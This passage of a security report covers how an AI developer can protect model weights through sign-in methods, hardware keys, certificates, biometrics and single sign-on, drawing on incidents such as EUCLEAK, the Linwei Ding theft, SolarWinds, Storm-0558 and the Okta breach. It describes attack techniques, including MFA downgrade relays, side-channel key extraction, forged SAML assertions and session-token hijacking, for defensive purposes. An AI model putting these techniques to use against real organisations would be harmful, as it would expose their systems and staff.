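| Text-message code | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 | 98.3% |
| App code | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | Too few cases | 99.0% |
| Push prompt | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 | 99.0% |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Two attempts, both blocked | Not reported |

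The column on targeted attacks matters most to a company with valuable weights. If an attacker has ten employees' passwords and makes one targeted attempt on each account, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 94% with text-message codes and 65% with push prompts, at Google's rates. This assumes the attempts are independent and that staff at an AI company are as easy to fool as the owners of the 214 Google accounts in the sample.

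The perfect scores for security keys are weak evidence because their margins of error, 25 and 28 points, suggest only about a dozen cases of each kind. The true failure rate could be well above zero. The case for keys rests mainly on how the protocol works and on incidents like Cloudflare's. Cloudflare says that both it and Google have reported no successful phishing of their staff since introducing keys.

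The age of the data also matters. Microsoft's later figures support Google's finding that text messages are weaker than prompts, but they show no real difference between app codes and prompts. They also don't separate targeted attacks from routine ones, so they can't show whether Google's 76% and 90% still hold. The Uber attack shows that the success rate for a single prompt is a poor measure of protection against an attacker who keeps sending prompts. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) cited a reduction of more than 99% from MFA but warned that attackers still get round it through phishing or session hijacking.

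Google's study also measured inconvenience. Among people who already used two-factor sign-in, 82% of text-message challenges succeeded, compared with 67% of security-key challenges. Almost nobody who tried to use a key failed. The people who didn't complete the key challenge mostly gave up or chose another method, perhaps because they didn't have the key with them. A company can reduce this problem by giving each employee a small key that stays in the laptop, as long as the key also requires a PIN.

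### Weaker methods left switched on

A security key adds little protection to an account that also accepts text-message codes. The attacker enters the stolen password on the real sign-in page, selects another way to sign in, and shows the user a fake page saying that security keys are temporarily unavailable. When the user types the texted code into the fake page, the attacker relays it to the real one.

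In Google's data, phishers who met a push prompt skipped it for another challenge 45% of the time, and they skipped text-message and app codes 38% of the time. Google limited the damage by offering only device-based challenges to accounts with a registered phone or other device, and by not offering an easier class of challenge after a failed attempt. As a result, some legitimate users had to wait to sign in until they could get back to a familiar device or network.

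The easier classes were much weaker. A question about where the user last logged in stopped only 10% of phishing attempts, since a phisher can use a fake page to ask the victim for the answer.

An employer can be stricter than Google because it can hand an employee a replacement key. It should turn off codes and prompts for every account that can reach sensitive artefacts, then look for existing exceptions, such as old tools that cannot handle FIDO2, temporary exemptions that never ended, or a help desk that resets accounts over the phone. Cloudflare required keys for every application, including older ones, so the attacker could not switch to an application with weaker sign-in.

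### EUCLEAK and the cost of copying a key

A hardware key should never reveal its private key, even to someone holding it, but *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that some did. The flaw was in software from the chipmaker Infineon, whose chips Yubico used in its YubiKey 5 series, the most widespread FIDO keys. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations.

These keys sign with a method called ECDSA. For each signature the chip picks a secret number *k*, which it uses once. The signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, and they satisfy

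*k* × *s* = *h* + *r* × *d*

where *h* is a digest of the message, *d* is the private key, and both sides count as equal if they leave the same remainder after division by a fixed number *N*. Anyone who sees the message and signature knows *h*, *r* and *s*. Only *k* and *d* are secret, so anyone who learns *k* can work out *d*.

As a toy example, suppose *N* is 23, *h* is 10, *r* is 4 and *s* is 3. An attacker who learns that *k* was 5 computes 5 × 3 − 10 = 5. So 4 × *d* must leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 23, and *d* is 7, since 4 × 7 = 28. In a real key, *N* has 78 digits and nobody can guess *k*.

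Infineon's chip leaked information about *k* through timing. One step of the calculation took slightly longer for some values than for others, and Roche could read the differences in the chip's electromagnetic field. Attacks that exploit physical traces of a calculation are called side-channel attacks.

To carry out the attack, a thief would first steal the victim's password, then take the security key without the victim noticing, open its plastic case and hold a probe over the chip while it signs. A few minutes of measurements are enough. The thief then returns the security key, and a computer recovers the private key in about a day, or in less than an hour with better software. The equipment cost about €10,000. Roche also used an oscilloscope that added about €30,000, but thought the cheaper one would have been enough.

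That is a small sum beside the tens of millions of dollars it costs to train a frontier model, so the price of the equipment alone would not deter a state or a large criminal group. Skill and physical access are harder to get. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how a team at the security firm NCC Group tried to repeat the attack in two weeks with a home-made probe. They captured the right signals but ran out of time before recovering a private key.

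Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate. The flaw affects YubiKeys with firmware older than version 5.7, which Yubico began shipping in May 2024. Owners cannot update the firmware, so they have to replace an affected key to remove the flaw. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* lists an affected Swissbit product series, and Roche also found the flaw in Infineon security chips of a type that many computers contain.

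The attack is harder if a credential always requires user verification, because the thief then needs the PIN or fingerprint as well as the key. Roche and Yubico both consider an affected key much safer than a code or no key, since remote phishing is far more common than secretly taking someone's key and opening it.

### Checking the model of key

A developer that allows only certain keys needs a way to enforce its choice. Otherwise an employee could register a cheap key bought online, or software that imitates a key. WebAuthn provides attestation, in which the device proves its model when the user registers it.

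The manufacturer puts an attestation key in each device, along with a certificate for that key. During registration, the device uses the key to sign a statement that includes its model number. The identity provider checks the signature, traces the certificate back to the manufacturer and looks up the model number on the company's list of approved models. If the model isn't on the list, registration fails.

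The same list can exclude device models with known flaws, as long as the manufacturer gave the corrected version a new model number. But attestation happens once, at registration, and covers only the device, so it does not show that the right employee is holding it.

EUCLEAK also weakened this check. Yubico warns that an attacker could extract the attestation key from an affected device and use it to make a fake YubiKey that passes for genuine. For its most sensitive accounts, a company should therefore drop the affected models from its list and register replacement keys in person.

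### Synced or device-bound

Early passkeys stayed on one device, so people who lost the device could lose their account. Apple, Google and several makers of password managers responded with synced passkeys. NIST updated its guidance to cover them in April 2024 with a supplement, *Incorporating Syncable Authenticators Into NIST SP 800-63B* (Galluzzo, Temoshok and colleagues, 2024).

Both kinds of passkey defeat relay phishing in the same way, because the browser and the signature work identically. The dispute is over how passkeys are stored and recovered. Supporters of synced passkeys argue that people who cannot get locked out need fewer fallback methods, and that a fallback is usually the weakest part of an account. Providers typically encrypt the passkeys and ask for something extra, such as the old phone's passcode, before releasing them to a new device.

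Critics of synced passkeys object that the employer often does not control the account that syncs them. If a researcher keeps her work passkey in a personal account, the security of the model checkpoints depends partly on how well she protects that account. The company may not know which devices have received a copy of the passkey, and it may be unable to delete those copies when she leaves.

The Twilio breach included a very similar attack on Authy, a Twilio app that can share a user's sign-in codes among several devices. The intruders registered extra devices to 93 of Authy's 75 million accounts and so received those users' codes. Twilio advised the users to turn off the setting that allows new devices. The attack affected a tiny share of users and involved codes rather than passkeys, but it would work the same way against any credential that syncs to new devices added to an account.

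OpenAI has sided with the critics for some of its users. According to an article from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind the standards, the company runs a programme that gives vetted security researchers access to its most cyber-capable models. From 1 September 2026, individual members of the programme must sign in with a passkey held in a physical key or return to ordinary access. The setting that enforces this also lets them switch off weaker methods. OpenAI protects its own staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys. The article is not a neutral assessment, because OpenAI had recently joined the Alliance and the maker of the keys supplied them at a discount.

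The disagreement is about whether the syncing account is easier to attack than the process for replacing a lost device. For a consumer service with millions of users, replacement is slow and easy to abuse, so synced passkeys are probably the safer choice. An AI developer has a few hundred people, knows them by name, and can give each a spare key, which removes most of the benefit of syncing for anyone who works with weights.

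### Larkmoor's choices

Larkmoor turns off text-message codes, app codes and push prompts for everyone.

| Tier | Sign-in method | What the identity provider will register |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Office | Synced passkey | Passkeys in a password manager that Larkmoor runs |
| 2. Research | Device-bound passkey in the work laptop, with a hardware key as a spare | Approved laptop and key models, checked by attestation |
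| 3. Frontier | Hardware key with a PIN, and a second one as a spare | Approved key models only, none affected by EUCLEAK |
| 4. Control | Two hardware keys with PINs, used for nothing else | The same models as tier 3, registered in person |

In tier 1, Larkmoor runs the password manager itself, which lets it see which devices hold a passkey and remove access when someone leaves. The 30 contractors also get accounts in the password manager, so they don't need to store a work passkey with their personal ones.

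Tier 2 staff sign in many times a day, and a passkey on the laptop lets them do so with the fingerprint reader, without having to find a hardware key. Malware that takes over the laptop may be able to use the passkey, but the research interface still doesn't return weights.

People in tier 3 can run their own code on frontier checkpoints, so Larkmoor wants an obstacle that malware on the laptop can't remove. A hardware key requires a touch for every signature, but it has no screen, so an employee can't tell whether she is approving her own request or one from malware. This is one reason tier 3 also limits output and grants access for only 30 days.

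The 12 people in tier 4 keep their dedicated keys in a safe when they aren't using them, so it is hard for a thief to borrow one unnoticed. A request to touch the dedicated key during ordinary work is also an obvious sign that something is wrong.

Larkmoor needs 304 keys: 240 as spares for tier 2, another 40 for the people in tier 3 (all of whom are also in tier 2), and 24 for tier 4. At an assumed $60 each, they cost about $18,000.

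## Using certificates and biometrics for people, machines and doors

FIDO2 works well for a person at a browser who can touch a security key. It is less useful for a laptop that joins the office network before anyone has signed in, an engineer who types commands to a training cluster, or a locked server room. Companies usually use certificates for laptops and command lines. For doors they use badges, sometimes with a fingerprint or face scan.

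### How a laptop's certificate gets it into the cluster

A service that uses FIDO2 has to keep a list of its users' public keys. Certificates make that list unnecessary. A certificate is a short file that names a device, person or program and gives its public key. A certificate authority (CA), a service that other systems trust to check identities, signs the file. The CAs, the certificates they sign and the means of cancelling those certificates make up a public-key infrastructure (PKI).

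Suppose Larkmoor prepares a new laptop for a researcher:

1. The laptop's security chip generates a private key and a public key. The private key never leaves the chip.
2. The laptop sends the public key to Larkmoor's issuing CA, which confirms that the request comes from a company laptop and that the key is in its chip.
3. The CA signs certificate number 4127. It contains the laptop's name and public key, what the laptop may use it for, and the dates between which it is valid, here 1 October to 30 December.

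Larkmoor also has a root CA, whose private key is kept on an offline device in a safe. Its only regular use is to sign the issuing CA's certificate. When staff built the training cluster, they copied the root's public key onto its gateway, so the gateway can follow a chain of signatures from any company certificate back to a key it already has.

On 14 November the laptop connects, and the gateway makes these checks:

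1. It verifies the signature on the laptop's certificate with the issuing CA's public key, and the signature on the issuing CA's certificate with the root's.
2. It confirms that both certificates are in date and that the laptop's allows this use.
3. It looks for number 4127 on the revocation list, a signed list of certificates that the CA has cancelled early, for instance because someone lost the laptop.
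4. It makes the laptop prove that it holds the private key, since anyone could send a copy of the certificate. The laptop signs a digest of the messages the two machines have just exchanged.
5. If every check passes, the gateway admits the laptop. The researcher still has to sign in.

The signature in step 4 covers only one connection, so a fake gateway cannot relay it to the real gateway. NIST calls this channel binding and considers it more secure than WebAuthn's method of tying a signature to a site's name. NIST also allows a device's certificate and private key to count as something the user has, provided the sign-in protocol is good enough for the assurance level. If a company relies on this, anyone who steals the laptop has one of the two factors.

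### Smart cards, SSH and the network port

A smart card holds a person's private key and certificate in a chip. The employee puts the card in a reader and enters a PIN, and the card signs with the private key. This works much like a FIDO2 hardware key with a PIN, except that any system with the root's public key can check the card, even if its owner has never registered there. The same card can often open doors. The drawbacks are that the organization needs readers, software for them, and staff to run a CA.

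Engineers usually reach a cluster through SSH, a program for typing commands on a remote machine. In the simplest arrangement, an administrator copies each engineer's public key to every server the engineer may use. For Larkmoor's 56 infrastructure engineers and, say, 2,000 servers, that makes 112,000 key entries. Software can manage them, but a server that misses an update will still accept the key of an engineer who has left.

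With SSH certificates, each server in a 2,000-server cluster needs only the public key of the company's SSH certificate authority. An engineer signs in each morning with her hardware key, and the authority signs a certificate that contains her public key, the accounts she may use on the cluster, and an expiry time eight hours away. The servers check the signature, the account and the time. If she leaves the company, her access to all the servers lapses by the end of the day without anyone deleting her key from each one.

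An SSH server checks the certificate only at log-in. Administrators sometimes overlook that a connection that is already open can therefore continue after the certificate expires. Larkmoor has to configure its servers to close old connections.

802.1X is a standard for controlling entry to the network itself. When someone plugs a laptop into a wall socket, the network switch blocks everything except authentication messages. The switch passes these to an authentication server, which checks the laptop's certificate and sends its own so that the laptop doesn't connect to an impostor. If the checks succeed, the switch opens the port and connects the laptop to the part of the network that the server specifies. A visitor's laptop gets internet access at most.

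Printers and cameras often cannot use 802.1X, so companies let them in by their hardware address, a number that an attacker can read off the device and copy. On a wired network, an intruder may also be able to hide a small device between an approved laptop and the wall, wait for the laptop to authenticate, and then send traffic through the open port. Encrypting the link between the laptop and the switch prevents this. Without that encryption, 802.1X is better at keeping out casual intruders than at keeping out a spy with access to the building.

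### When to choose certificates over FIDO2

Certificates suit devices and programs, including training jobs, because they don't require a person to be present. For web applications, FIDO2 is simpler because the company doesn't have to run a certificate authority or distribute revocation lists.

An engineer who logs in over SSH can combine a hardware key with a short-lived certificate. OpenSSH, the most common version of SSH, can keep the private key in a FIDO2 hardware key and require a touch at each login. Issuing a certificate for that key that expires after eight hours gives the engineer a temporary credential that malware cannot copy.

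Certificates also suit isolated networks. Under RAND's SL3, people who work directly with the weights use such a network, where they may be unable to reach the company's usual sign-in service. A server there can check a smart card using only the root's public key and a recent revocation list, which staff can bring in by hand. FIDO2 would work too, but the company would have to run a separate sign-in server inside the network and register every key with it.

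### Stolen issuing keys, slow revocation and forgotten certificates

The worst failure is the theft of an issuing CA's private key. The thief can make certificates for any laptop or administrator, and every system that trusts the CA will accept them. The CA has no record of them, so it cannot list them as revoked. In 2011 intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Browser makers stopped trusting the company, and it went bankrupt.

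A developer should store the certificate authority's (CA's) signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs on request but does not reveal its keys. An intruder who controls the CA's software can't copy the keys but can still misuse them by having the module sign certificates. Larkmoor therefore treats changes to the CA as tier 4 actions, which need a second person's approval, and compares the module's count of signatures with the CA's records.

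Revocation can also be too slow. Suppose a thief who has seen a laptop's owner enter her PIN steals the laptop at 18:00 on Monday. The owner reports the loss at 08:10 on Tuesday, and Larkmoor revokes the certificate five minutes later. But the gateway downloaded its daily revocation list at 08:00, so it accepts the laptop until 08:00 on Wednesday, nearly 24 hours after the revocation. The gateway could instead check each certificate with the CA when a device connects. If the CA doesn't respond, a gateway to model weights should refuse the connection, even though this interrupts researchers' work, because otherwise an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the check.

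Short-lived certificates depend less on revocation and are less likely to be forgotten while they are still valid. An engineer might give a test server a ten-year certificate so that expiry never interrupts her work. Years later, she has left and the server is in a cupboard, but its key still gives access to the cluster. A CA can prevent this by refusing to issue certificates that last longer than, say, 90 days. The company then needs automatic renewal and somebody to monitor it, because an unnoticed failure can lock out every laptop.

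### What a fingerprint reader compares

A certificate does not show who is using the key. This is one reason to add a biometric, which is a measurement of the body or behaviour.

When an employee enrols a finger, the fingerprint reader extracts features such as the points where ridges end or divide, and stores them as a template. Later readings never match exactly, because she may press harder or have wet hands, so the reader calculates a similarity score and accepts anything above a threshold. If her finger scores between 65 and 95 out of 100 and a stranger's occasionally reaches 70, a threshold of 60 will sometimes admit the stranger, while a threshold of 75 will sometimes reject her.

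A laptop, phone or security key with a fingerprint reader keeps the fingerprint template on the device and unlocks a private key when a finger matches it. An attacker needs both the device and a way to fool its reader, and has to repeat the work for every victim.

Readers can instead send each new measurement to a central database of templates for comparison. One break-in could then expose every employee's template, and employees cannot change their fingerprints. An intruder who can edit the database could also enrol his own fingerprint under someone else's name. NIST recommends local comparison because central systems allow attacks on a larger scale. If a company does compare centrally, NIST requires it to authenticate the sensor before the scan and to send the data over a protected connection.

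### NIST's conditions

NIST accepts a biometric only as part of multifactor authentication with a physical authenticator, such as a security key, so a fingerprint plus a password does not qualify. Users must present the biometric each time they authenticate, and must always have a non-biometric alternative. NIST bans voice comparison.

The false-match rate, the chance that the system accepts a random stranger in one comparison, must be no higher than 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group. The previous limit was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. The system should reject the right person less than 5% of the time. After five failed attempts in a row, it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each new try, and after 50 it must switch the biometric off. Systems with approved detection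 of fakes may allow 10 failed attempts before the delays begin and 100 before the biometric is switched off.

The false-match rate applies to strangers who present their own fingers, but a determined attacker will try to imitate an authorized user. NIST points out that biometrics are not secrets, since people leave fingerprints on objects and a camera can capture a face. It requires detection of fakes for faces but only recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and it suggests that fewer than 7% of fakes should get through. That is up to 700 times the rate for random strangers. If each of ten tries had an independent 7% chance, a fake would succeed at least once 52% of the time, although in practice a fake that fails once will often fail again.

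This is why a biometric should not be the only check. If an attacker has copied a user's fingerprint, most of the protection comes from the laptop, card or key that he must also steal.

### One finger against 500 templates

The false-match rate applies to a single comparison, so the number of comparisons matters as much as the rate. If a system makes *n* independent comparisons at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false match is

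1 − 0.9999ⁿ

When someone presents a badge first, the system compares their finger with one template. If the door reads only the finger, the system has to compare it with the templates of everyone who might be there.

| What the stranger does | Comparisons | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Five tries with one person's badge | 5 | 0.05% |
| One try at a finger-only door, 12 people enrolled | 12 | 0.12% |
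| One try at a finger-only door, 500 people enrolled | 500 | 4.9% |
| Five tries at the same door | 2,500 | 22% |

These figures are approximate because repeated tries with the same finger tend to give similar scores. The stranger can avoid this problem by using different fingers, and trying all ten would give him a 39% chance at the door with 500 people. Under NIST's old limit of 1 in 1,000, a single try at that door would have had the same chance of success.

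A finger-only door for 500 people would need a false-match rate of 1 in 5 million to be as safe per attempt as a badge-and-finger door with a rate of 1 in 10,000. Some fingerprint readers may achieve that, but a developer should ask for test results instead of accepting a rate that the manufacturer measured in one-to-one comparisons. A false match between two employees who are both allowed in is also a problem, because the door may record one under the other's name and make the log less reliable for investigators.

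### Badges, fingers and guards

Many older badges transmit a fixed number, which someone with a concealed reader can copy in a crowded lift and write to a blank card. Newer badges hold a secret key and use it to answer a new challenge from the reader each time. This prevents copying, but a stolen or borrowed badge still works.

RAND recommends MFA at the entrances to critical areas partly because badges can be cloned. Its baseline controls also include guards, surveillance, and badge and biometric systems at facilities that house AI computing equipment, with camera footage and entry logs kept for 90 days. The guards and cameras are needed because a door reader authenticates one person, and others can follow that person through the open door.

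In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was using fingerprint scans to control entry to some areas of its offices, as part of a wider tightening of security against espionage. The protection the scans give depends on how many people's fingerprints each scan is compared with, and on whether staff must also present a badge.

NIST wrote its biometric rules for computer sign-in, but Larkmoor applies them to the rooms where people can work directly with the weights. Each employee's badge holds a secret key and her fingerprint template. The door reader uses a cryptographic challenge to check the key, then compares her fingerprint with the template on the badge. Larkmoor keeps no central fingerprint database.

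She must also have an alternative to the fingerprint check, for instance if she cuts her finger. A stranger has a 1 in a million chance of guessing a six-digit PIN on each try, which is lower than the chance of a false fingerprint match. But unlike a finger, a PIN is easy to lend to a colleague along with a badge. Larkmoor therefore has a guard compare the face of anyone who can't use the fingerprint check with the photograph on file.

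### Linwei Ding and the borrowed badge

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 to help AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) lists the controls he worked under. Guards and cameras covered the buildings, employees entered with badges, and only certain people could enter some floors. Each device had to authenticate before connecting to the corporate network, and every employee used two-factor authentication. Google gave access to the files that Ding later stole only to employees whose duties related to them, including Ding.

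Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, he copied material from Google's source files into the Apple Notes application on his company MacBook, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google monitored and logged certain transfers, but according to the indictment this method helped him evade immediate detection. He uploaded more than 500 files, about ten a week on average.

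The files covered the design of Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them. They did not contain model weights, and documents like these are too small for their theft to cause a noticeable jump in network traffic. RAND makes a similar point about a model's architecture, which an engineer could memorize.

In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered Ding a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, to build software for training large AI models. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

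Google did notice when the engineer uploaded more files on 2 December 2023. On 8 December he told an investigator that he had only wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had destroyed all copies. He did not mention the earlier files. Trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* showed that he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer after signing the statement, less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

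Ding was in China when he spoke to the investigator. On that day, and on 4 and 6 December, another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office in the United States, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. The employee told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would appear to be at work. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* identifies the employee as an intern.

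Google had an automated check that might have exposed the trick. It compared where an employee badged in with where the employee's account connected from, and alerted security staff if the two differed. But such a check has no connection to compare if the traveller stays offline, and it can miss him if his connection appears to come from the country where his badge was scanned. On 29 December, having just learned that Ding had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing, Google's investigators watched footage from the building's entrance and discovered the scans. The company locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier.

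The original indictment contained four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 prosecutors replaced it with one containing seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, as the US Department of Justice announced in *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. A San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 in January 2026. In August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, but the theft convictions stood. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

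On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

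A door that required a fingerprint as well as a badge would probably have stopped the colleague from using Ding's badge. It would not have prevented the theft, because Ding had uploaded the trade secrets at least seven months before the December scans. His laptop was genuine, his sign-ins were his own, and his job entitled him to read the files. Google would have done better to block uploads from company laptops to personal accounts, or to let engineers read the most sensitive designs only in a tool that prevented copying.

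The case also suggests that 90 days is too short a time to keep entry records. Ding had also been in China from October 2022 to March 2023. If Google had kept footage for only 90 days, investigators in December 2023 could have seen the recent scans but could not have checked whether anyone had used his badge during that earlier trip.

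## Putting access behind single sign-on

Hardware keys and certificates protect only the systems that require them. An AI developer uses many systems with their own accounts and sign-in pages, and some of these accept nothing stronger than a password. With single sign-on (SSO), each system sends users to the identity provider to sign in and accepts the provider's signed statement of who they are.

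### One sign-in from start to finish

Suppose one of Larkmoor's infrastructure engineers wants to change a setting in the storage console, the web page where staff manage stored files.

1. She opens the console in her browser. The console has no session for her, so it sends the browser to the identity provider with a new request number, here 8114.
2. She touches her hardware key and enters its PIN.
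3. The identity provider starts a session of its own and leaves a session token in her browser, so that the next application she opens can sign her in without another touch.
4. The identity provider writes a short statement containing her username, how she signed in, its own name, the console's name, the request number and an expiry time five minutes away. It signs the statement with its private key.
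5. Her browser passes the signed statement to the console.
6. The console verifies the signature with the identity provider's public key. It also checks that the statement names this console, answers request 8114 and is still in date.
7. The console looks up what she may do, starts a session and gives her browser a second session token, which works only there.

Without the check on the console's name, whoever ran the lunch-ordering site could collect a statement meant for that site and use it to log in to the storage console. The request number and expiry time stop someone who finds an old statement in a log from reusing it.

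The identity provider's session token is more useful to a thief than the other one, because the thief can use it to get a new statement for every application the engineer is allowed to use.

Two standards define these messages. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is the older one and calls the signed statement an assertion. OpenID Connect calls it an ID token.

| | SAML | OpenID Connect |
|---|---|---|
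| Format | XML | JSON |
| Route to the application | The browser carries the assertion | Usually the browser carries a one-time code, and the application exchanges it for the token directly with the identity provider |
| How the application gets the public key | Usually an administrator installs it | The application downloads it from a published address |
| Typical use | Web applications, especially older business software | Web and phone applications, command-line tools |

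OpenID Connect builds on OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. The identity provider can therefore also issue access tokens, which let a program call a service such as email or file storage, and refresh tokens, which let it get new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Larkmoor chooses OpenID Connect where an application supports both standards, mainly because replacing a signing key then takes no manual work at each application.

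### What a developer gains

Larkmoor has 14 systems that hold training artefacts or control access to them. With SSO it can set the rule for each tier once, at the identity provider. An old application that cannot handle FIDO2 still gets the protection of a hardware key, as long as it accepts SAML.

Single sign-on also gives investigators one log of sign-ins. If an account opens the code repository, the experiment tracker and the storage console within four minutes at 3 a.m., investigators can see that without matching usernames across separate logs.

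Single sign-on (SSO) may help most when people leave. Suppose each person has 14 separate accounts and administrators remember to close each one 98% of the time. The chance that they close all 14 is 0.98¹⁴, or 75%. If 60 people leave in a year, about 15 will keep at least one working account. With SSO, disabling one account blocks new sign-ins to all 14 systems, though sessions that are already open may continue until they expire.

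The drawback of single sign-on (SSO) is that the identity provider's signing key becomes as valuable as everything behind it. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of getting through the storage console's own sign-in and a 1% chance of taking over the identity provider. SSO would halve the risk to the console, but an attacker who succeeded could enter all 14 systems. So for a system that holds frontier weights, SSO is an improvement only if the identity provider is harder to break into than the system's own sign-in. That condition is easy to meet when the alternative is a password, but much harder when it is a small isolated system with its own hardware keys.

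### Forged assertions after SolarWinds

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in Orion, a SolarWinds network-management product. The code gave them initial access to the networks of organisations that used Orion. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) attributes the campaign to APT29, a Russian state hacking group.

Microsoft described some networks where the intruders gained administrator permissions and used them to reach the certificate that signed SAML assertions. With its private key, they could sign a forged assertion for any user, including the most privileged. Cloud services accepted the forgeries because the signature was correct. *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, notes that the services did not check such claims with the identity provider. MFA could not stop the intruders because they never had to visit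 the sign-in page.

The US National Security Agency's *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) argues that none of this is a flaw in SAML's design. SAML's security depends on the machines that authenticate users and sign the assertions, and the intruders controlled those machines. The agency also described attackers with enough privileges to create their own keys and identities, or even a fake SSO system. A developer should therefore set up an alert for any change to the list of identity providers that an application trusts.

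A forged SAML assertion leaves one trace, a sign-in at the service with no matching event in the identity provider's records. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Detecting APT Activity from known TTPs* advises organisations to look for such sign-ins. If Larkmoor's storage console logs a sign-in at 03:12 and the identity provider issued no assertion for it, someone else signed that assertion. The comparison works only if both logs are stored where the intruder cannot edit them.

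### Storm-0558 and Microsoft's 2016 key

A developer can rent its identity provider from a cloud company, which probably has more security staff. The developer then depends on signing keys that it cannot inspect. In May 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group with ties to China, began reading email at 22 organisations using tokens it had signed with a Microsoft key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and industry experts, traced how the attack became possible:

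1. Microsoft issued the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. It meant to retire the key in March 2021.
2. Staff replaced consumer signing keys by hand. After a major outage linked to that work in 2021, they stopped replacing them, and Microsoft had no alert for old keys that were still active.
3. Storm-0558 obtained the key.
4. At customers' request, Microsoft had published a single list of signing keys for both consumer and business accounts. It had not adequately updated its software libraries to tell the two kinds apart, so its email service for organisations accepted tokens signed with a consumer key.
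5. The group could now forge a token for essentially any mailbox on that service.

The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The department noticed the intrusion on 15 June because it had paid for a premium log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual entries. Few if any other victims had bought that log. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June.

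Nobody has publicly established how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed, but it then found no such file containing the key. It took more than six months to correct the post. Microsoft also believes, without direct evidence, that the theft is connected to a 2021 intrusion, when Storm-0558 copied an authentication token from an engineer's compromised device and used it to enter the corporate network.

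The Board blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called the company's security culture inadequate. It recommended that cloud providers replace signing keys automatically, perhaps monthly, use separate keys for separate customers, and store keys in isolated systems. It also recommended that providers record every token they issue and reject any token not in the record, as Google does for much of its own system. The Board acknowledged that this check does not work for outside services that rely on a cloud company's identity provider. A developer that rents its identity provider would therefore still have to compare logs for those services.

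Larkmoor requires both an SSO sign-in and a signature from a tier 4 member's hardware key to decrypt its weights. The service that holds the decryption keys checks the signature against its own list of the 12 members' public keys. An intruder with a forged SSO assertion could open the storage console but would copy only encrypted files. Maintaining this separate list is manageable for 12 people but would take too much work for 400.

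### The tokens in Okta's support files

In 2023 another intruder stole genuine tokens from the sign-in company Okta, rather than forging them as the intruders in the previous two cases did. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) gives the company's account of the causes.

An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in the browser of a work laptop. The Google account held the username and password of a service account, an account meant for software, in Okta's customer support system. An intruder most likely got these credentials by breaking into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Between 28 September and 17 October, the intruder used them to open files belonging to 134 Okta customers. The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023) reports that Okta had 18,400 customers in total.

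Some of the files were recordings of browser traffic, which customers send so that support engineers can reproduce a fault. These recordings can include the browser's session token. The intruder used tokens from the files to hijack sessions at five customers.

Cloudflare, whose hardware keys had stopped the July 2022 phishing attack, was one of the five. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five lessons learned from Okta's support site breach*, a Cloudflare employee had recently opened a support ticket that included a session token. The token gave access without a sign-in, so the keys did not help.

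Okta was slow to find the cause. The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, and Okta at first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. Its investigators then missed the downloads for 14 days because they were searching for the log event that appears when someone opens a file through a support case. The intruder had used a separate Files tab, which produces a different event. On 13 October another customer, BeyondTrust, supplied the intruder's network address, which led Okta to the service account. Okta revoked the tokens on 17 and 19 October, 18 and 20 days after the first report.

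Okta's *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) reported that the intruder had also downloaded a list of customers' names and email addresses, which would be useful for phishing. The easiest precautions for a developer are to remove tokens from any recording before sending it and to sign out of the recorded session.

### Why a stolen token works without the key

A hardware key is used in step 2 of the sign-in but not after step 3. From then on, the browser attaches a session token to every request, and an ordinary application accepts the request from any machine that sends the right token. ID.nl's *AI-account gehackt via sessietokens* (2026) compares the token to a festival hand stamp, because the guards check the ticket once and anyone who copies the stamp can then walk in.

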